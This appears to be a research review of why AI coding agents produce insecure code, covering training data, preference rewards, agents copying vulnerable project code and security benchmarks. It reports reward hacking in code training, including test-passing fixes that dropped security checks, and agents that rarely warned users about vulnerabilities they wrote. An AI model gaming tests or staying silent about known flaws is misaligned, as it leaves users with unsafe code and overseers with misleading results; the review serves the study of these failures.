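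Sometimes the user quickly recognises a vulnerability, a colleague refuses to merge the change, or an automatic scanner flags it before the code goes into the product. If the user then removes the edit, a reward based on kept edits will reflect the removal. Companies that check their code carefully would therefore provide better feedback. Cursor could also track edits for months and count a later security fix as a late rejection, but programmers rewrite code for many other reasons, and the model would have changed many times by then.

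In the certificate example, the incentives could favor the unsafe repair. A user asks the agent to get rid of the connection error. If the agent writes an empty trust manager, the program connects, the user moves on, and the edit stays. To make the safe repair, the agent may have to ask the user to find the server's certificate, and an impatient reply could count against the agent. The agent's question also resembles the evasive questions that Cursor had to discourage, even though this one is necessary. Cursor says it wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the user's request here is clear, even though it is easy to carry out badly.

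### Giving security its own score

The problems described so far come partly from combining every quality into a single preference. A developer can instead train a reward model to score security separately. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) did this in *Themis*, with separate scores for correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security.

Much of their training data came from changes to projects on GitHub. They selected changes to a single file, used trained classifiers to sort them by purpose, and kept those that several AI models agreed had a single clear aim. If a change fixed a vulnerability, they labeled the new version as more secure than the old one. These labels still depend on developers' approval of their own changes, but each is tied to a reason, unlike a vote on Stack Overflow. During training, most examples included an instruction stating which quality to judge.

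The researchers then tested how often various reward models preferred the better of two pieces of code. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Themis, 32 billion parameters | 94% | 95% |
| WorldPM, 72 billion, with further preference training | 86% | 69% |
| AceCodeRM, 32 billion, built to judge correctness | 74% | 50% |
| Themis, 8 billion | 92% | 93% |
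| Themis, 8 billion, trained only on correctness | 90% | 76% |
| Themis, 8 billion, trained only on security | 79% | 87% |

AceCodeRM did no better than chance at judging security. The three 8-billion-parameter versions are the fairest comparison because they differ mainly in their training data. The version trained on all five qualities gave the best results for both correctness and security, so learning about security did not make it worse at recognising working code. The version trained only on correctness was nearly as good at judging correctness but much worse at judging security.

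WorldPM was trained on votes and other general preferences, yet it chose the more secure version in 69% of pairs. Some of that may come from other differences between the versions, since Paul and colleagues note that improvements to qualities such as security often come with functional changes. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that approval generally teaches models to prefer insecure code.

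Themis had an advantage in this test because about three quarters of the 991 security pairs came from GitHub changes collected in much the same way as its training data, although from different projects and later dates. The labels can also cover only flaws that somebody noticed and fixed. The GitHub changes used for training were made before March 2019, when moving a program to TLS 1.1 could still be considered a security improvement. A reward model therefore needs new examples when security advice changes.

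A reward model must also stay reliable when an assistant is trained to raise its scores, which the limited check in Wen and colleagues' experiment failed to do. Paul and colleagues tested their models on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had been altered to fool an automatic judge. The largest Themis model still chose correctly about 82% of the time, but the smallest did so only about half the time. These pairs tested correctness, so we don't know how well the models resist disguised vulnerabilities. Training an assistant with the scores would be the real test, but the researchers did not do this.

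Developers would still have to decide how much the security score counts. In the earlier example with *q* = 0.4, secure code scored 0.41 points lower on general approval, so adding a security score that favored it by more than 0.41 points would put it ahead. But if developers add the two scores, insecure code can make up the difference by being faster or easier to read. They could instead give no reward to code that fails the security check, but then any mistake by the checker would do more harm.

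### What companies disclose

Little is public about how much approval matters in training the leading assistants. Paul and colleagues write that training for code mostly avoids reward models and relies on running the code. Cursor's account is consistent with this. It describes simulated programming tasks as the main way of training models like Composer, and says live feedback is added to make up for what the simulations miss. Jackson and colleagues say in the article on Tab that most other companies train on fixed datasets or pay people to label outputs.

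Alibaba's researchers report that adding their reward model, trained on Stack Exchange votes, to the company's internal training pipeline improved results by 4% to 8% on its own evaluations. The evidence for GitHub Copilot is indirect. In 2022, the programmer Parth Thakkar found that Copilot used a small model with 11 inputs to decide whether to show a suggestion. Jackson and colleagues guess that this model predicted acceptance, but say nobody outside GitHub knows what it was trained to predict.

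Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published how much weight they give to approval, test results and security checks when training their current assistants. Even knowing the exact balance between approval and ordinary tests would not tell us whether training discourages insecure code, because insecure code can satisfy both.

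## What coding assistants inherit, and from where

A common argument holds that coding assistants write insecure code because people approved insecure code before them. It has four premises:

1. Assistants learn from code that includes approved but insecure examples.
2. Preference training does not remove the habits they pick up from it.
3. Those habits appear in the code that assistants write.
4. No other training corrects them.

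Coding assistants are trained on text that contains plenty of insecure code, and they reproduce some of it. Developers can correct this with further training, but nobody has properly tested how ordinary preference training affects it. The code already in the user's project can also have a large effect on what an assistant writes.

### Insecure code in the training text

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, examined the Stack v2, a public collection of almost 600 million versions of source files, made for training code models. They looked up each version in an archive of public projects and found that someone had later changed 17% of them. Bug fixes made up 17% of those changes, so about 3% of the collection had a bug that a programmer had already fixed somewhere. Even after its makers removed duplicates, the collection contained code affected by 6,947 publicly recorded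 vulnerabilities.

This method finds only flaws that somebody noticed and described. Scanning the code directly gives figures that depend on the tool. *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) used the static analysis tool Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions and found quality problems in 4.98% of them. About a fifth of the flawed functions, or 1% of the total, had security problems. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) scanned 113,811 Python functions with Bandit, a tool that looks only for security problems. Bandit flagged 6%, but some of its warnings concern minor matters such as web requests without a time limit.

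Most of this code has no sign that anyone approved it. The training data for DeepSeek-Coder, the model that Improta and colleagues used, was 87% code and 10% English text from GitHub and Stack Exchange, so votes and accepted-answer marks could have applied to only a small part of it. In the Stack v2, 58% of the file versions had never changed since their creation, which Jahanshahi and Mockus take as a sign that few people used them. They also cite earlier work suggesting that choosing projects by stars, GitHub's version of upvotes, does little to improve training data.

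Popular answers still have some extra influence, because programmers copied them into many projects and a model may train on every copy. But the original page often includes warnings that the copies lack. *SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that takes code a model has written, finds relevant Stack Overflow discussions, and prompts the model to revise the code in light of them. The revised code had fewer vulnerabilities, so a model that trains on whole pages could learn from the warnings as well as the flawed code.

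### From training text to output

Improta and colleagues provide the best evidence that models reproduce the flaws in their training text. They further trained two copies of a small version of DeepSeek-Coder, one on all 4.4 million functions and the other on the same set without the functions that Semgrep had flagged or that were not valid Python. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 short descriptions.

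| | Trained on everything | Trained on cleaned code |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one flagged problem | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Flagged problems of all kinds | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Security problems (derived) | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| Test problems solved correctly | 51% | 50% |

Cleaning the training data reduced the number of flawed functions by almost two thirds and hardly affected how often the code worked. Most of the flagged problems concerned maintenance or good practice. Security problems fell less, by about 45%, from roughly nine per thousand functions to five.

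Some of the remaining security problems probably came from the model's original training data, which the researchers could not clean. They used Semgrep both to remove flawed examples and to count flaws afterwards, so the result covers only flaws that Semgrep recognises. The model also made some mistakes of its own, often leaving out the parentheses needed to call a function, which human programmers rarely do.

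Other studies offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Improta and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cotroneo and colleagues in which models wrote more vulnerable code as the share of vulnerable training examples rose, but the training sets had fewer than 700 functions. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code models, counts ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output.

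Xia and Alalfi also trained one model on all the code and another on cleaned code, but they tested each with only five requests, and most of the output didn't work. In the one case they could compare, the first model inserted a username directly into a database query, which lets an attacker change the query, while the second used placeholders, the safe method. Xia and Alalfi call this weak evidence.

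### What later training changes

The effect of preference training depends on what people prefer, and the code improves when they choose for security. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) describes small models trained on pairs of programs labelled for security. The best of them beat much larger models of the time by 30% to 50% on security tests, though the larger models were still better at coding in general.

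Yin and colleagues compared two ways of using such examples. Models trained only to imitate secure code wrote secure code in 84.2% to 90.3% of cases. Adding direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs, raised the range to 84.7% to 91.2%, though one model got slightly worse. Preference training alone improved security somewhat, but mostly less than imitation.

Several other methods work too:

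- *Secure-Instruct* (2025) reports that training on secure examples raised the share of secure code from CodeLlama-7B, an older open model, from 47.6% to 69.8%. Training on secure and insecure examples together helped less.
- *PurpCode* (2025) describes a model that first learned security rules and then received rewards for following them. Each stage made its code more secure.
- *ProSec* (2024) reports more secure code with no significant loss of general usefulness.

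Other training can therefore correct insecure habits, but it may have drawbacks. *Secure-Instruct* tested a CodeLlama model that other researchers had trained for security with a method called SafeCoder. Only 7.1% of the model's attempts were both working and secure, a smaller share than before that training. Most of these results come from small models trained specifically for security, not from the leading assistants.

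Training can also unintentionally make code less secure. *SoK* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers further trained two open models on text unrelated to programming. The models' code still worked but had more vulnerabilities. Hazardous text increased vulnerabilities by 34%, more than twice as much as harmless text did.

### The missing experiment

To find out how human approval affects the security of an assistant's code, researchers would need an experiment that varies only the preference labels. They could train several copies of one model on the same pairs of programs, with a secure and an insecure solution to the same task in each pair. One copy would learn from ordinary users' choices, another from security experts' choices, and a third from random labels. The researchers would then run and attack the code that each copy wrote.

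If the copy trained on users' choices wrote less secure code than the copy trained on random labels, the users' preferences would be the cause. If the two copies wrote equally secure code, training on those preferences would neither harm nor improve security. The copy trained on random labels is necessary because *SoK* shows that further training can change security even when the examples are unrelated to security.

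No published study appears to have tested how training a coding assistant on popularity affects the security of its code. Yin and colleagues trained on pairs labelled for security and then measured security, but had no comparison group trained on popularity. Paul and colleagues varied which quality their reward models learned to judge, but did not use those models to train an assistant. Wen and colleagues trained a model against a limited check, but measured whether its programs were correct, not whether they were secure.

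Comparing a model before and after all its later training is easier but less informative. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) does this with three pairs, each a base model and the version its makers trained to follow instructions. The later training changes many things at once, so a difference between the two versions can't show what the preference labels contributed.

### Assistants compared with Stack Overflow

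If assistants simply inherited Stack Overflow's flaws, their answers to the same questions should have roughly the same flaws. Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024), in *Just another copy and paste?*, tested this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They took 1,429 Stack Overflow answers about Java security from a dataset curated by Chen and colleagues, gave ChatGPT the same questions, and compared the code from both using the static analysis tool CodeQL. Only 108 pairs of answers could be compared, because CodeQL needed code that compiled and most Stack Overflow snippets are fragments.

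CodeQL reported 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the Stack Overflow code. Hamer and colleagues call this difference significant (p = 0.02), but their test treats each vulnerability as independent, and one Stack Overflow snippet had 24. A test that compared the two snippets in each pair found no significant difference (p = 0.25). Slightly more ChatGPT snippets than Stack Overflow snippets had at least one vulnerability (87 versus 83).

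But the two sources often had different flaws. CodeQL found 274 distinct vulnerabilities, counting repeated flaws in a snippet once, and only about a quarter appeared in both the ChatGPT and Stack Overflow versions. ChatGPT put passwords or keys in the code 36 times, compared with 20 for Stack Overflow, but avoided a mistake with random numbers that appeared 16 times in the Stack Overflow code. Improper certificate validation, the flaw in the certificate example, was about equally common in both (13 and 12 times).

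The small overlap suggests that ChatGPT was not just repeating the answers to these questions. It could still have learned the flaws from other public code.

Rashidi (2026), in *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, made a similar comparison with newer models, using 31 programming tasks where security matters, such as storing passwords and handling uploaded files. The 117 human samples came from Stack Overflow answers with positive scores, so all had some approval. Another 411 samples came from nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Rashidi searched all the code for patterns associated with good and bad practice.

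| Pattern | Stack Overflow | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strong password hashing | 17% | 100% |
| Database queries with placeholders | 50% | 88% |
| Checking the signature on a login token | 65% | 95% |
| Secret written into the code | 0% | 36% |
| Running a command through a shell | 14% | 42% |

The models did best when the safe choice was a well-known library function, such as one for hashing passwords, and worse when the code had to guard against a danger that the request didn't mention. When asked to fetch a web address supplied by a user, for example, they often wrote code that didn't check where the address led, which could let an attacker reach a company's internal servers.

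A separate test of repairs showed a similar pattern. Models fixed 77% of vulnerabilities, including nearly all those that let attackers change database queries. They had more trouble adding missing checks. In 16% of cases, they removed the dangerous code without adding a safe replacement.

These results count against simple inheritance, since the models used much better password hashing than the popular answers did. But the figures are rough. The search patterns could detect calls to a strong hashing function, but not whether the code used it correctly. Some samples are also very small. The 17% for password hashing in human answers is one answer out of six, and the figures for shell commands come from seven human and twelve model samples. Ten of the 31 tasks had no human answers.

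Rashidi's text also contradicts the results table in one place. According to the text, human answers let any website call a service more often than model answers do, but the rates in the table are 25% for human answers and 32% for model answers.

### What makes a comparison fair

Egli and Balebako (2026) argue in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that people and models should get the same instructions, work under the same conditions and have their code checked in the same way. Rashidi's comparison does not meet this standard. The Stack Overflow contributors were answering particular people's questions, often years ago, and could leave out anything the asker already had. The models were asked for a single complete solution, and their samples were about three times as long. A complete program needs a value where the secret goes, so the instruction may have caused some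 of the hardcoded secrets. Many were placeholders, which are dangerous only if the programmer forgets to replace them.

The human answers are also older than the models' code, so comparing them mixes the difference between people and models with the difference between old and new advice. The comparison is reasonable for a programmer choosing between the two today, but it doesn't show that models are better than people at security.

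Samples can also drop out unevenly. Egli and Balebako planned to have five models solve 13 exercises 60 times each, for 3,900 programs. Only 2,615 (67%) gave correct results and went on to the security check. All of their human solutions, which they took from published collections, worked. If a model often fails the hardest exercises, a comparison of working code will mostly cover the easier ones.

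The security check flagged too few problems to show whether people or models did better. The problems seemed to depend more on the exercise than on the model, and people and models tended to make similar mistakes on the same exercise. The models may have inherited these mistakes, but some exercises may also lead anyone to make a particular mistake. Changing the training data, as Improta and colleagues did, can separate these explanations in a way that comparing finished code can't.

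### Code already in the project

An assistant can also pick up a flaw directly from the user. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* describes a test in which researchers put 100 Stack Overflow questions to GPT-3.5, all from threads with insecure encryption code. The model repeated almost every flaw in the questions, and only three of its answers had no flaws. When the researchers asked for a "secure" solution, 42 answers had none. They judged strictly, always counting one common encryption mode as a flaw even though it is safe in some programs.

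Other early models often missed flaws in the code they received. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) reports that Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 detected and warned about vulnerable code in Stack Overflow questions 12.6% to 40% of the time.

Today's coding agents are far more capable, but they also read much more of the user's code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of similar code nearby, to test how this affected what the agents wrote.

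The first experiment tested three agents, based on GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 96 tasks were to write 24 small web services in each of four programming languages. The agent had to write each service in a folder next to up to five finished services, which it didn't need for the task. The researchers had prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished service. A solution succeeded only if it passed every functional test and resisted every attack.

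The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed a piece of code where programmers had once fixed a memory error, and asked the agent to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check and one where it didn't. A solution succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old error did not crash it. This experiment tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in addition to the other three agents.

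| Comparison | Average difference in success rate | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Web services: insecure neighbours or none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Web services: secure neighbours or none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| C and C++: insecure or secure similar code | −35.4 points | −25.0 to −49.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop in the C and C++ experiment, from 91% to 42%. In one task from OpenSC, a program for smart cards, the model read a neighbouring file with similar code. It included a data length check only when that file had one.

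The 35.4 and 3.4 point figures are not directly comparable. The C and C++ experiment had no version without surrounding code, because an agent can't complete part of an existing project without the rest. Its figure therefore combines the harm from insecure code with the benefit from secure code. The equivalent figure for web services is 7.8 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference arises because agents have to study the surrounding code in C and C++ projects, but could ignore the neighbouring web services. They also chose C and C++ tasks for which the project contained very similar code, so the effect on a typical task may be smaller.

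The agents seemed to copy specific patterns rather than become generally careless. When the neighbouring services had only vulnerabilities that could not occur in the new service, the effects were small and inconsistent.

The same thing could easily happen with certificate checks, which Sun and colleagues did not test. If a project already contains the empty trust manager from the certificate example and a user asks an agent to connect to a second server, the agent may reuse the trust manager because that is how the project makes connections. The existing code may also look trustworthy because the project's maintainers merged it.

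### Knowing and doing

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ solutions from three of the agents and asked each agent to review its own work for bugs. On average, the agents identified the specific vulnerability 69.9% of the time. In separate copies of the same conversations, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, the agents said they had followed similar code in the project that had the same kind of flaw.

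An agent's explanation of its own choices may be wrong, but here the experiment supports it, because changing the nearby code changed the results. The review figure is harder to interpret. An agent may have noticed the problem only when asked about bugs, because the question prompted it to look. The researchers also asked only agents that had written vulnerable code, so the figure doesn't show how often agents would raise a false alarm about safe code.

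Following a project's conventions is often sensible. If similar functions don't check the length of their data, another part of the program may have already checked it. In these tasks, that assumption would have been wrong, and the agents rarely mentioned the risk. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the vulnerability in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did.

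Sun and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the tasks:

- Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style made them copy more of both the good and the bad. For GLM 5.3, the harm from insecure web services doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In C and C++, the gap between secure and insecure surroundings grew for every agent, to as much as 55 points.
- Telling agents to be careful not to copy bugs narrowed the gap in C and C++ for every agent. With web services, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to the level it reached without neighbours, but did nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also gained less from secure neighbours than when they were told to follow the style, so the warning seems to have made them rely less on existing code of any kind.
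- A general reminder to follow good security practice made the web services substantially more secure, even without neighbours. In C and C++, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the similar code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it wasn't.

The success of such a simple reminder suggests that the agents had learned about security in training but didn't always use that knowledge without being asked. Sun and colleagues recommend training agents to question the code around them, which might help more with this than cleaner training text. They also suggest that agents review their work before finishing, and that developers fix known vulnerabilities before giving an agent new tasks.

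Fixing old code first could matter more as agents write more of a project. Each vulnerable change that maintainers accept becomes another example for the next agent to follow. In the web service experiment, the harm grew when the number of insecure neighbours rose from one to five. Sun and colleagues studied only single tasks, so they did not show that projects get worse over time. Secure code spreads in the same way, so a project that starts with good examples could improve.

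## Running the code: functional tests and security tests

Coding agents often write vulnerabilities that they can recognise when asked, so someone has to check the finished code. One way is to run tests, which give the program an input and check what it does. Functional tests check that the program does its job, while security tests attack the running program and check that the attack fails. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that code can pass ordinary functional tests even if it validates certificates improperly.

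### Testing the certificate repairs

To test the two repairs, a tester first runs a server with the company's own certificate and checks that the program connects and fetches the right page. The tester then forges a certificate with the same server name, runs a second server with the forgery, and checks that the program refuses to connect.

| Code | Functional test: company's server | Security test: forged certificate |
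|---|---|---|
| Original program | Refuses (fail) | Refuses (pass) |
| Empty trust manager | Connects (pass) | Connects (fail) |
| Safe repair | Connects (pass) | Refuses (pass) |

The original program passes the security test only because it rejects everything. A program that did nothing would also pass, so researchers often report the joint pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the code passes both the functional and the security tests.

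The forged certificate tests only one attack. The tester would need another security test, using a valid certificate for a different site, to catch programs that never check whose certificate they received, like those in the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues.

### Passing tests as a training reward

AI companies also use tests to train models. The model attempts a task, a computer runs the tests, and the model gets a reward if its code passes. A long or confident explanation can sway human raters, but it doesn't affect the test results. If all the tests are functional, though, insecure code can still earn the reward, just as it can satisfy an asker who only checks that the error has gone.

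Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the certificate repair, 60 safe and 40 unsafe. The safe repair takes more steps, so assume that 80% of the safe attempts pass the functional test, compared with 95% of the unsafe ones. If the model then trains on the attempts that passed, it will see 48 safe and 38 unsafe repairs. The safe share has fallen from 60% to 56%, although nobody preferred the unsafe code. Adding the forged-certificate test would remove all 38 unsafe repairs.

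Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found code with missing security checks that had passed its tests and ended up in a model's training data. The makers of this open coding model had trained it on about 5,000 records of an agent fixing bugs, keeping only fixes that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these fixes alongside the correct ones, and 169 (19.4%) behaved differently on a case that the bug report described. An AI reviewer judged 60 of these 169 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong and most of the others harmless. One wrong fix, for a service that issues access tokens, dropped the checks for an encrypted connection and for the signature method. No person checked the reviewer's verdicts, and a second AI reviewer marked 32 more fixes as wrong.

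Developers can add security to the reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a simple formula:

reward = 0.6 × share of functional tests passed + 0.4 × security score

Under this formula, working code with the worst security score earns 0.6, while code that has a perfect security score but fails every functional test earns 0.4. The security score came from static analysis, which found nothing wrong with any program in the small pilot, so the score made no difference there. Developers could instead reward only code that passes every check, but a model that rarely writes such code would have little to learn from.

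Good tests also take a lot of work to write. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) states that functional tests are often infeasible for a large and varied set of training requests. Its reward instead combines a vulnerability check with measures of how much the code's length and structure have changed. Without a check like this on length and structure, a model could get the security reward by writing nothing.

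### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Researchers also use tests to measure finished models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether six coding agents write secure code when nobody asks them to. It started from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 were publicly recorded, and security experts based the other 35 on flaws in their own companies' Java code.

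Each vulnerability gave three tasks, 450 in total. The agents had to fill in missing functions (155 lines on average), rewrite whole files (1,782 lines) or rebuild a larger part of the project (4,120 lines). The specifications described what the code should do and never mentioned security. The agents could run the project and write their own tests, but they could not see the researchers' tests. On average, a task had about 11 functional tests and 7 security tests.

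Most of the public vulnerabilities already came with tests, but many of those only searched the source code for certain words. A programmer could pass some of them by adding the right comment and leaving the vulnerability in place. The experts therefore rewrote the tests with help from an AI agent, so that each security test attacked the program from outside and observed the result. They then checked the tests on several versions of each program:

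- The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests.
- The repaired version had to pass both.
- The vulnerable version with the repair pasted in as comments had to fail the security tests.
- The unfinished program that the agent received had to fail both.

The researchers also removed old copies of the code and the project's history, and cut off internet access, so agents couldn't look up the answers.

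| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

The best model wrote working code for 91% of the tasks, but almost three quarters of that code still had the vulnerability. A user who accepted any code that worked would have approved the vulnerable code too. *SoK* warns that the figure in the last column can hide a loss of functionality. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matches GLM 5.3 in that column, although it finished far fewer tasks.

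These results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Every task is based on code where a real programmer had made a security mistake. For the public vulnerabilities, the researchers favoured large repairs in large projects. They also kept only tasks where the vulnerable version passed the functional tests, so those tests could not expose the flaw.

Alibaba's Qwen team helped create the benchmark, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications before being tested on them. The model came third, and Wu and colleagues see no sign that it had an advantage.

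Larger tasks were harder to complete, but models did not consistently do worse on security. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint pass rate rose from 20.0% when it filled in functions to 30.7% when it rebuilt part of a project. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent with more freedom is less likely to follow the structure of the old, vulnerable code. They write that security was flat or rose for every model, but in their figures it fell for three of the six, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose rate dropped from 22.7% to 16.0%.

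### From a request to a failed security test

One task used a Java program that stores settings and lets users export and import them. It imports settings from a ZIP archive of text files in YAML, a common format for settings. The researchers removed the source file that handled imports and exports and asked each agent to write it again. The specification required the program to turn each YAML text into a set of names and values, but let the agent choose how.

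Kimi-K3 read eleven related files and wrote 207 lines of Java. It read the YAML with the library's default method, `new Yaml().load(text)`. It then compiled the project and wrote its own tests, which showed that the code would report success on a damaged archive without importing any settings. It fixed this and extended its tests from 27 checks to 33. The code passed all 33, as well as the 14 hidden functional tests.

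The code failed all four hidden security tests. A YAML file can contain a tag that names a Java class, and the default loading method creates an object of whatever class the tag names. The tests uploaded settings files containing such tags. Three of the uploads created a new file on the server, and the fourth made the server contact a machine controlled by the testers. An attacker could use the same flaw to run code on the server.

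Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed all the tests by using the same library's `SafeConstructor` option, which rejects such tags. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM 5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi-K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code didn't compile. Kimi-K3 had tested its work carefully, but only with files that an honest user might upload.

### Which vulnerabilities the agents avoided

Success varied a lot by type of weakness. The table combines all six models.

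| Weakness | Vulnerabilities | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| File paths and uploads | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Turning untrusted data into objects | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
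| Information exposure | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to fetch something the attacker should not be able to reach. Only 3 of 126 attempts at these tasks produced code that both worked and was secure. For information exposure, only 1 of 144 attempts did.

Agents did best when the defence was a normal part of writing good code. In a task from the image library libheif, the program had to follow a list of references that could be empty. Five of the six models handled the empty list, which also prevented a memory error.

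The agents did worst when they had to work out a rule that the specification didn't state. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, fetches files from addresses that users supply. A user could make it read a file on the server itself by entering that file's address. The official fix lets the program read only files inside its models folder, but none of the six models added this check.

Some of these failures are debatable, including some in the information exposure tasks. In one task from syft, a tool that lists the components of a program, the agents had to define a group of settings that included a password. The specification said that this group would appear in the program's output, and all six models followed the surrounding code and let the password appear too. They were arguably following instructions, but users of syft publish some of that output and would not want their passwords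 in it.

The benchmark covers 24 types of weakness but not CWE-295, improper certificate validation, so it can't measure how often these agents would write an empty trust manager.

### Old vulnerabilities from memory

Wu and colleagues' experts read 20 failed attempts by each model to find out why they failed. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and occasionally loosened a strict check. Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. In the libheif task, only GPT-5.6 Sol left out the empty-list check, and its code closely resembled the original vulnerable version.

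Copying a flaw from existing code is a more direct kind of inheritance than learning a bad habit from many examples. It may be less common in new projects, since these tasks asked agents to rebuild public code that the models could have seen in training. The researchers don't report how many of the failures involved copying.

Different models often secured different tasks. At least one of the six succeeded on 198 of the 450 tasks (44.0%), while the best single model succeeded on 113 and all six succeeded on only 19. To match the 44.0%, a user with six working programs would still have to find out which one was secure. The figure may also partly reflect luck, since each model had only one attempt per task and might have succeeded on others if it had tried again.

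### Earlier benchmarks

Soon after coding assistants appeared, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot on code where security mattered (*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, 2021). Wu and colleagues report that about 40% of Copilot's completions in that study were vulnerable. Pearce and colleagues judged the code by static analysis and by reading it, without attacking the running programs.

BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025, has models write the server side of web applications, then tests the running programs with attacks devised by experts. For example, one task tests whether an attacker can make a service that converts ZIP files reveal a secret or overwrite files.

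SusVibes, also from 2025, tested whether agents working in existing Python projects could write code that programmers had once got wrong. Songwen Zhao, one of its creators, reported at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 that the agent that most often wrote working code did so on 57% of tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure.

Newer models have improved more at function than at security. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a study by Ilya Kabanov that tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on SusVibes and an older benchmark, CyberSecEval. The models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, up from 44% to 61% for earlier models. Lagonsin writes that 24% to 36% of all answers were both working and secure, but *The Weather Report*, from Checkmarx, the security company that paid for the study,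 presents this as the share of working code that was secure. Checkmarx's version better fits Lagonsin's statement that two thirds to three quarters of the working code had a security flaw.

### Why one benchmark gave 87%

Some tests produce much better results. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, five separate attempts at each of 48 tasks from the CWEval benchmark. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts and both worked and was secure in 86.7%.

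CWEval's tasks are self-contained, their solutions average only 10 lines, and the danger is often easy to spot from the request. One task is to write a function that lists the contents of a folder supplied by the user. Another is to write a function that redirects users only within a given website, so the security rule is part of the request.

The choice of vulnerabilities probably explains more of the gap than task length does. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, no model secured more than 24.7% of the function tasks, even though these were much shorter than the others. Wu and colleagues picked cases where real programmers had failed, and many of the defences depended on how people would use the whole program.

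The two studies also used different models. CWEval has been public since 2025, so Sonnet 5.5 may have seen its tasks in training. An 87% score is encouraging for small functions with familiar risks, but it is much weaker evidence about large projects.

A third benchmark supports the lower figures for existing projects. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has 145 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. When six models saw only the file they had to complete, 56.9% of their solutions worked, and 12.6% both worked and were secure. Showing the models the relevant safeguards from elsewhere in the project raised the second figure to 24.8%, so most solutions still failed at least one test.

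### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for working code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". The joint pass rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM 5.3, and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose by only about one percentage point. The added sentence had little effect on whether the code worked.

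For the three models that improved, the joint pass rate reached about 50% on memory safety, file paths and deserializing untrusted data. The rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest. A general reminder doesn't specify which data an agent should withhold or which addresses it should refuse.

Reminders helped much less in other studies:

- Yu and colleagues saw a gain of 1.3 points, partly because some of the code became too strict and rejected harmless input.
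- Claude Code gained 1.2 points in Al Mamun and Uddin's study. Its code became more secure but worked less often.
- Kabanov's models gained 1 to 8 points on tasks in existing projects.

These studies used different models, tasks and wording, so it is hard to say why Wu and colleagues' reminder worked so well. Claude Code also had little room to improve, since it started at 86.7%.

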